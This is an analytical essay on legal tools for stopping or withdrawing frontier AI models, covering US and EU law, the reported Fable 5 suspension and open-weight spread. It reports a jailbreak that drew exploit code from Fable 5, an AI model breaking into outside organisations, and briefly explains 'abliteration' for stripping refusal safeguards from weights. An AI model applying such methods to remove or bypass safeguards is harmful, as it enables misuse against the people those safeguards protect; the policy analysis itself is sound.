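An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It would also bind anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them, which should include a cloud partner that keeps hosting the model at the developer's request. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would cover models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original weights, so the developer could not relaunch a slightly altered version under a new name. It would also cover distilled models, but only those made after the Secretary served the order.

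The order would apply to some models whose operators it would probably not bind. A stranger who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them is not acting in concert with the developer, and neither is a rival that distils the model against the developer's wishes. A rival that finished distilling the model before the order would be even safer from enforcement, unless the Secretary separately found that its own model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

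The definition of deployment also has a gap, because it excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company might describe a limited public trial, like Microsoft's Bing test in India, as evaluation. The Secretary could avoid that argument by restricting development and internal use as well as deployment, which the bill allows.

If the developer ignored an order, the Attorney General could ask the Washington court for an injunction. The judge "shall" issue one on proof that someone has violated the order or is about to, and the Attorney General would not have to show irreparable harm. The power to act before a violation is especially useful against an open-weight release. If the Attorney General learned on Thursday that a company would post a suspended model's weights on Friday, the judge could forbid it immediately, and an executive who posted them anyway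 would be in contempt of court. The bill also provides for daily fines and prison terms.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Another House bill from the same week would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors were responding to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

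### Making the breach enough

Section 8 still requires the Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing a final order. A veto statute could let a judge issue an injunction based solely on proof that the developer has violated the veto or is about to, because the committee would already have judged the danger.

A judge who cannot review the veto may have to enforce a mistaken one, so the developer should have another way to challenge it. It could do so in a separate, fast case, ideally before the release. Section 8 works like this for final orders, since the developer cannot dispute an order's validity when the Attorney General sues to enforce it. A veto statute would have to include a similar clause expressly, because the Supreme Court held in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025) that a court hearing an enforcement case should normally decide for itself whether an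 agency has read the law correctly, unless Congress has barred it from doing so.

A veto would also last until the committee lifted it, whereas the Secretary would have to make a new case every 90 days. Renewal protects a developer from an outdated order, but it also lets the developer relaunch if an official misses a deadline or a new Secretary takes a different view.

### New York and California

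New York came fairly close to enacting a law that would have let a judge block a release. The RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's bill text allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a violation. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training and evaluation.

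However, the Attorney General would have had no committee decision to rely on, and so would have had to persuade the judge that the risk was unreasonable. That would probably have taken weeks of argument between experts, and the model would have stayed on the market in the meantime unless the judge granted a temporary order.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amended version largely follows California's SB 53 and drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. An older New York law still lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business. But under the amended act, that illegality would be something like a missing incident report or a breach of the developer's own framework. A court might stop a release that the framework clearly ruled out, but developers can write their frameworks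 to avoid this.

Early drafts of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful models, went further and let a court order a developer to delete a model and its weights. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the version history in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and removed the deletion clause. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), let the Attorney General seek an injunction and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The Attorney General could have asked for deletion under that wording, but a judge might have counted the removal of the explicit power against the request.

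The final bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. This applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have covered weights that other people had downloaded. The injunction was important because fines generally depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, summarises the remedy for a breach that had not yet hurt anyone as "only injunctive relief". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

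### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has already made companies delete models, though for misusing data rather than for defying a veto. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with children's data collected without their parents' consent.

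Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a broader order in 2023 over its use of facial recognition to look for shoplifters. It had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. A veto statute could include a similar requirement to notify others. The developer knows which cloud partners and business customers hold copies of a model, and a court could order it to tell them all to delete their copies.

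These orders rest on the idea that a company should not keep what it made by breaking the law. That reasoning applies less well to a veto violation, because a developer usually trains its model lawfully and breaks the law only by releasing it. All three companies also settled, so the FTC never had to defend deletion in court. A developer that had spent a billion dollars on training would fight deletion much harder than Everalbum did.

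Deletion would also make little sense after an open-weight release, because it would destroy the developer's copy, which is probably the best guarded, and leave everyone else's. It makes more sense for a hosted model whose developer has defied a veto more than once. Even then, a judge could forbid the company to run the model but leave the file intact, in case the committee later changed its mind. Deletion is also hard to verify. The FTC relies mainly on a sworn statement from the company, and even a very large model fits on a few hard drives.

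### Civil and criminal contempt

Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. Civil contempt is mainly meant to make a party obey. For example, the judge might fine the company $5 million a day until it switches the model off. The judge can also order the company to compensate people harmed by its disobedience. The other side must prove the disobedience by clear and convincing evidence, and the company has a defence if there was a fair ground of doubt about whether the order forbade what it did.

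Criminal contempt punishes a party for what it has already done. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the disobedience was wilful, and a jury if the penalty is serious. A judge cannot avoid those protections just by calling a large fine civil. In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a miners' union because the trial judge had imposed them for past conduct without a jury.

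Once a model's weights are published, a judge loses the most useful part of civil contempt, because mounting fines cannot make a company do something impossible, such as recall every copy. The court could still order compensation or punish the publication itself as criminal contempt, but both come too late to stop it. This is a strong reason to get an injunction before the release.

Judges normally ask federal prosecutors to handle criminal contempt. If the prosecutors decline, federal rules require the judge to appoint another lawyer. In 2019, federal prosecutors declined to prosecute Steven Donziger, a lawyer who had won a pollution judgment against Chevron in Ecuador and later defied court orders in New York. The judge appointed private lawyers to prosecute him, and he received a six-month sentence in 2021. A court could use the same power if the Justice Department was protecting a developer,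 but the president could still pardon anyone convicted.

### Epic v. Apple

The App Store dispute between Apple and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, shows how a rich company can delay complying with an injunction. Epic sued in 2020 after Apple removed Fortnite from its store. On 10 September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways to pay. She gave Apple 90 days to comply, but an appeals court put the order on hold the day before the deadline. The order took effect only on 16 January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

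Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them, compared with its usual 30%. After paying their own card fees, app developers would save little or nothing. Apple also showed customers a warning screen. Epic went back to court in March 2024, and the judge held hearings in May 2024 and February 2025.

On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had wilfully violated the injunction and that a finance executive had lied under oath. She banned the new commission with immediate effect and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges against Apple and the executive. No public charges appear to have followed.

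Apple changed its US rules within days of the contempt ruling, nearly three years and eight months after the original order. Appeals took about 28 months, and Apple's partial compliance and the contempt proceedings took another 15. A leading AI model can be out of date in less than 15 months. Apple's quick change suggests that a contempt ruling works, but Epic needed more than a year to get one.

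In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a complete ban on commissions went too far. It told Gonzalez Rogers to consider what fee Apple could fairly charge. The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*), but limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). In August the justices gave Apple another short delay by pausing the lower-court proceedings, which Gonzalez Rogers had refused to do (Law360, *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*).

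Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an injunction, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. The 2021 order did not mention commissions, which supports Apple's argument about the text, even if its fee defeated the order's purpose. In late November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft urged the Supreme Court to uphold the contempt ruling (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The Court will probably decide by the summer of 2027.

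If Apple wins, the wording of an injunction against an AI developer will matter even more. A company ordered to stop "releasing" a model might close its public website but keep serving business customers through its API, or call the product a research preview. The judge would need to name the hosted service, the API, cloud partners, downloads and altered versions, and forbid any other access by people outside the company.

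## Withdrawing a model that runs on servers

A developer ordered by a judge to stop supplying a hosted model can usually do so within minutes. Ending all use of the model takes longer, because other companies may run copies of it, resell access to it or have built their own software around it.

### How a developer switches off a hosted model

A developer hosts a model by loading its weights onto many servers, often in several data centres. Each user request specifies a model, and the developer's software sends the request to a server where that model is loaded. To switch a model off, engineers configure that software to reject requests for it or send them to a different model. They can then unload the weights and use the servers for something else. The weights stay in storage, so the developer can restore the model about as easily as it switched it off.

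The developer can withdraw the model from its own website, apps and API, but cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft may run their own copies. An order should require those partners to stop running the model and to delete or lock away their copies of the model file.

Resellers usually don't hold a model's weights. For example, Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a service called AI Gateway that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models. If a developer and its cloud partners stop serving a model, a reseller without the weights can't offer it either.

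Many requests come from customers' software running unattended. A program may request a model by an alias, a name that points to whichever version is newest, or switch to a second supplier when the first one fails. So when a model is withdrawn, the program could break, or keep using the model through a supplier that has not yet cut it off. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to check aliases, fallback settings and secondary platforms for this reason.

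A veto that covers only release would let the developer's staff keep using the model after every customer has lost access. They could still use it to write code or help train its successor. To stop internal use, an enforcer needs a separate power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

An inspector can check that API requests to the withdrawn model fail, but the developer could still be serving it under another name. Comparing answers from the developer's other models with saved answers from the withdrawn one would help, though a little extra training could make the match less clear. Server logs and the software that directs requests are better evidence, so the enforcer should have a right to inspect them.

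### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide on the evening it received a government order. It had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

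Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with the Trump administration, which also feared unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon was one of the companies selling Fable 5, so the warning came from a business partner familiar with the model.

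The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted these requests.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

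Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The letter had not ordered a general shutdown (CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). An Associated Press story timed 10:29 pm, about five hours after the letter arrived, reported that the models were offline (ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)).

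Customers had little or no warning. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at once, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Existing sessions began to fail, and new requests quietly fell back to another model. Vercel, a reseller, told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

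The government argued that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this argument persuasive, because officials who fear that a dangerous capability is leaving the country can stop the flow first and settle the technical dispute later. However, when Just Security analysed the legal basis, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so the public had little with which to judge the argument.

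Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It warned that recalling models on those grounds as a general rule would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

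Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks, and all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could check it. If the finding is right, the suspension did very little to reduce the hacking ability available.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. Earlier in the year, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company sought limits on military use, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution, but called it "cartoonish" either way. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy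 for Anthropic, which had advertised how dangerous its own model was (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government allowed access to resume in stages. In a letter on 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also dropped the licence requirement for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to the passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

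Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

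Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these commitments (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### What the suspension proves

The June case shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model from users worldwide in an evening, even when several large companies resell it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which a cloud service lacks. This is a good argument about tracking what each foreign user does with a model, but it is less convincing about stopping the service, because the servers are a chokepoint and the government needed to reach only one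 company to close it.

The case also suggests that a binding order matters. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and it was already fighting the Pentagon's label in court, yet it obeyed the letter within hours. It had strong reasons to do so, since a wilful breach of US export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison, and the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

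But Anthropic complied, so nobody had to force it. It also hadn't defied anyone by releasing the models, because the government's pre-release testing scheme, which Trump had set up ten days before the order, was voluntary. A developer that has already ignored a veto has shown that it will accept some legal risk, and it may ignore the next order too.

Enforcement depends largely on who owns the servers. If the developer rents them from a cloud company, a court can order that company to stop running the model. The cloud company usually has many other customers and little reason to risk contempt for one of them. Google and xAI own large data centres, so an enforcer would have to rely on fines, contempt proceedings and, in an extreme case, sending officers to the site. A court might also order internet providers to block the service, as Brazil did with X, but business customers with private connections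 could be harder to cut off.

The legal basis of the June order is also untested. US export rules have traditionally not covered foreigners' use of software that stays on an American server, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. An analysis in Lawfare therefore found it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce might have had a better argument about particular outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter targeted the models themselves.

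Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Because Anthropic complied and the government backed down within three weeks, no court decided whether this use was lawful. A veto statute could avoid this question by defining "release" to include access over the internet.

The order's wording also caused trouble, because the government wanted to exclude only foreigners and Anthropic could not identify them. Anthropic cooperated by shutting the models off for everyone, including Americans. A defiant company could instead add a box asking users to confirm that they are American, then claim to have complied. An order to switch off a named model for everyone is much easier to check.

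### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a general legal power to have a model taken off its market. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where "necessary and appropriate". General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and all the models in this section are of this kind.

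The Commission cannot switch off a model itself. The Act lets it "request" that the provider withdraw the model, and this request has legal force because a provider that ignores it can be fined under *Article 101*.

The Commission would normally take several steps before asking for a withdrawal. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a formal alert (European Commission's *Article 92*). The panel issues alerts by simple majority, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

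The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promises binding and close the matter. Lutnick's bargain with Anthropic looked rather similar, but the EU procedure requires the Commission to adopt a formal decision, which should make the promises easier to enforce.

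In an emergency, the Commission may be able to skip some of these steps. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it does not repeat that condition for withdrawal. The Commission could therefore argue that it may request a withdrawal as soon as one is necessary and appropriate. A court would still ask whether a milder measure would have worked, and without an evaluation the Commission might struggle to show that it would not have.

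In July 2026, the Commission adopted procedural rules that let it act faster in these cases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The rules took effect on 10 August (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)).

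An interim order is the closest the EU comes to stopping a release at short notice, but it has two legal weaknesses. First, the AI Act allows the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but EU law does not normally let such secondary rules create powers that the main law lacks. Second, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, explicitly provides for interim measures, while the AI Act has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models. A developer would probably ask the EU's courts to annul an interim order on these grounds, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

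The other weakness is that the Commission cannot fine a company for disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 does not list this as conduct it can fine. The Commission could get around this by fining the company for the underlying breach, or by repeating its demand as a request under Article 93. Ideally, it would issue the interim order and the request on the same day.

If a company released a model that an expert safety committee outside the EU had vetoed, the veto would help the Commission prove a breach of the AI Act, although defying it would not in itself be a breach. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company that had ignored the veto would have a hard time showing that it had done this.

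### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expects to use its formal powers where those dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

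The first test concerns OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and a similar one in which an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Euronews reported that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

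The Commission has moved even more slowly than California, which had already sued OpenAI in November. Part of the delay may come from a dispute among lawyers over whether the Act's research exemption covers incidents that happened during testing. The exemption largely stops applying once a company offers a model to customers in Europe.

Staffing is likely to remain a problem. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can send a withdrawal request quickly if another body has already judged the model, but it will take much longer if it has to build the technical case from the beginning.

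Italy has shown that a European authority can move faster. On 30 March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country within about a day. It restored the service on 28 April after changing its privacy practices. In January 2025 the same regulator acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator acted about as quickly in both cases, so the bigger difference was how much each company wanted to keep doing business in Italy.

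### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in the Act

The AI Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall do not quite fit models, because legislators wrote them for AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the "withdrawal of an AI system" and the "recall of an AI system" but has no matching definitions for a model.

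Withdrawal there means a measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means a measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. A deployer is an organisation or person using a system for more than private purposes. The definition of recall does not mention other developers, who often receive models and build them into their own systems.

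A court would probably apply the definitions to models by analogy, since the words "withdraw or recall the model" in Article 93 would otherwise mean nothing. The company could still argue about the details, especially if it faced a fine for getting them wrong. The Commission can avoid most of that argument by listing the steps it wants, such as ending API access, removing the model from named cloud platforms and deleting partners' copies.

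"Making available on the market" is a safer term to rely on, because the Act defines it for models as well as systems. It means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free public trial in one member state would count if the company ran it as part of its business. For a hosted model, ending that supply has nearly the same effect as a withdrawal and a recall combined, because users have no copy of their own.

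The same phrase limits the measure's reach. A developer could block European customers and go on selling the model everywhere else, and a European with a VPN might still get through. The developer's own researchers could probably keep using it, because they are not a market. The June suspension was almost the opposite, since the US order applied to foreigners even inside the developer's own offices.

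### What withdrawal leaves behind

Switching off a model does not undo what people have done with it. If someone used Fable 5 on 10 June to find a flaw in a bank's software, they still knew about it on 13 June. Neither the government nor Anthropic has described any such harm from those three days. After a more dangerous release, the most useful response might be to warn the people at risk.

Records of past use make such warnings possible. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Under a 30-day limit, a company could start deleting launch-day records a month after the release, while the legal dispute was still going on. A withdrawal order should therefore also require the developer to preserve its logs.

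Saved outputs are harder to deal with, because a rival can use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during one of those campaigns, the developer running the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. At 100 requests per account per day, 24,000 accounts would collect about 7 million answers in three days.

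Training an existing model on a few million of a leading model's answers can teach it some of the leading model's most valuable skills, though it will not reproduce the leading model. Withdrawing the leading model quickly therefore matters even when nobody has yet misused it.

Someone might also steal the weights while the model is live. A released model may sit on servers in many places, and more engineers at more companies may be able to access the weights. After a theft, the developer can still switch off its own service, but the thief can run the model without any of the safeguards. A veto cannot remove this risk, because the weights exist as soon as training ends and could be stolen before release. Withdrawal reduces the risk somewhat if the cloud partners also delete their copies.

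Customers who depend on a model will press for its return. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested so strongly that the company promised within a day to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI could reverse its own decision, but a regulator would face the same complaints from many more groups, including hospitals, banks and other government departments.

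The Fable 5 suspension drew pressure from abroad, although the model had been on sale for only three days. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to rely less on American AI. A developer that kept a forbidden model running through a year of appeals would have far more customers who depended on it, and would use their hardship as its main argument for keeping the model online.

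### Immediate or phased shutdown

Developers usually retire models slowly. Anthropic, for example, normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so that customers can test a replacement. A shutdown after a veto could also be phased. The developer would first stop accepting new customers, then close the public apps, and finally cut off businesses after a fixed period.

This helps customers who did nothing wrong. A company may have rewritten its software around the model, and a replacement can behave differently in small ways that cause errors. Greenberg Traurig warned that switching to another model might require checks on customer contracts and data rules. Security teams could also lose a tool halfway through repairing the flaws it had helped them find.

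A two-month phase-out would prolong the risks that led the committee to forbid the release. If the end date were announced, rivals would also know how long they had to collect the model's outputs. And a guaranteed phase-out would reward the developer for its breach, because it could sign up customers quickly and then earn money from them for another two months.

Immediate shutdown with narrow exceptions seems the better default. The June case roughly followed this pattern, though nobody had planned it. Everyone lost access on the first night, and two weeks later the government allowed a limited group of organisations it trusted to use the model. A committee could grant exceptions faster by publishing a short application form for essential users and answering applications within days. It could require those users to keep logs, and require the developer to hand over any profit from serving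 them.

Even an immediate shutdown can allow a few hours for work in progress. An AI agent may be halfway through moving a company's database when the model is shut off, and stopping there could do more damage than letting it finish. The developer could refuse all new tasks at once and give running tasks until the end of the day to reach a safe stopping point, unless those tasks are themselves dangerous.

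The timing should also depend on how long the model has been available and why it was vetoed. Fable 5 customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Someone who has relied on a model for a year may have nothing to go back to, so older models warrant a longer transition. A few weeks of notice would do little harm if the committee vetoed the model because the developer had not finished its paperwork, but the committee should not wait for customers to update their software if it feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

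## What can still be done once weights are published

Once a developer has published the weights of a vetoed model, no order to the developer can bring back the copies people have downloaded. An enforcer can still make the model harder to find and more expensive to run, and can help the people it endangers protect themselves.

### How published weights spread

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading large files to Hugging Face or, in China, to Alibaba's ModelScope. People download the files to private disks and company servers, and some upload them again from their own accounts. Others share them over BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Pirate Face, a site that turns open models into BitTorrent links, promises that they "can never be taken down". A court might close the site, but the files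 would stay available as long as someone kept sharing them.

If the model is very large, the enforcer has a little time. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November 2026, take up about 1.4 terabytes even in compressed form (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Downloading them takes about 31 hours over a 100-megabit home connection, but less than 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit data-centre line. A judge who acted on the day of release might do so before hobbyists had finished downloading the weights, but cloud companies would already have them.

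Many people may be waiting for a model's weights when they are published. Nearly 3,700 developers were in line half an hour before the files for an earlier model, Kimi K3, appeared on 27 July 2026, according to 李 (2026), *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*, a report in China's National Business Daily. The model collected more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first 30 minutes, a record for the site. Likes don't measure downloads, but the cloud companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks all announced support for the model on the first day, so they must have had working copies by then.

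Download totals are enormous but are a poor measure of the number of copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. A People's Daily article, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (人民日报, 2026), gives a Chinese ministry figure of more than 10 billion for Chinese models alone. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including repeated requests from automated tests, but a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand servers is counted only once.

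Users start altering a model almost immediately. About a week after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that users had already made more than 500 derivative models and downloaded them five times as often as the original. Many derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of 1.86 million models, traces family trees through many generations. Models at least two steps removed from an original account for 7% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

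Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users alter the models to remove such safeguards. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity. To remove it, a user records how that activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights to suppress the difference. Users call this "abliteration". Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, does it with a single command. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) found that people published about 89 new models with their safeguards removed each month before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month afterwards.

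Removing a leading model's restrictions can take a week or less. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. By 11 November someone was advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), though the label doesn't prove the alteration worked. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at little more than a thousand dollars for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is unusually good at hacking.

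An attacker may not even need to alter the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but the finding fits the judgment in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that protections for open-weight models remain immature.

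### The LLaMA leak

Meta was the first large developer to try to recall a leading language model. It announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that forbade commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The same day, another user proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on the software-sharing site GitHub.

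Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. On 6 March Meta asked the site to remove them, and it did. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded LLaMA from an unofficial copy, and GitHub took the script down the next day.

Neither step affected the BitTorrent copies. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had fine-tuned for less than $600. They soon took their public demonstration offline, but they had published their method and other people repeated it.

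The licence seems to have had more effect than the notices. Most businesses avoided LLaMA because they could not lawfully use it, and several groups spent months training substitutes that companies could use. This became less pressing in July, when Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

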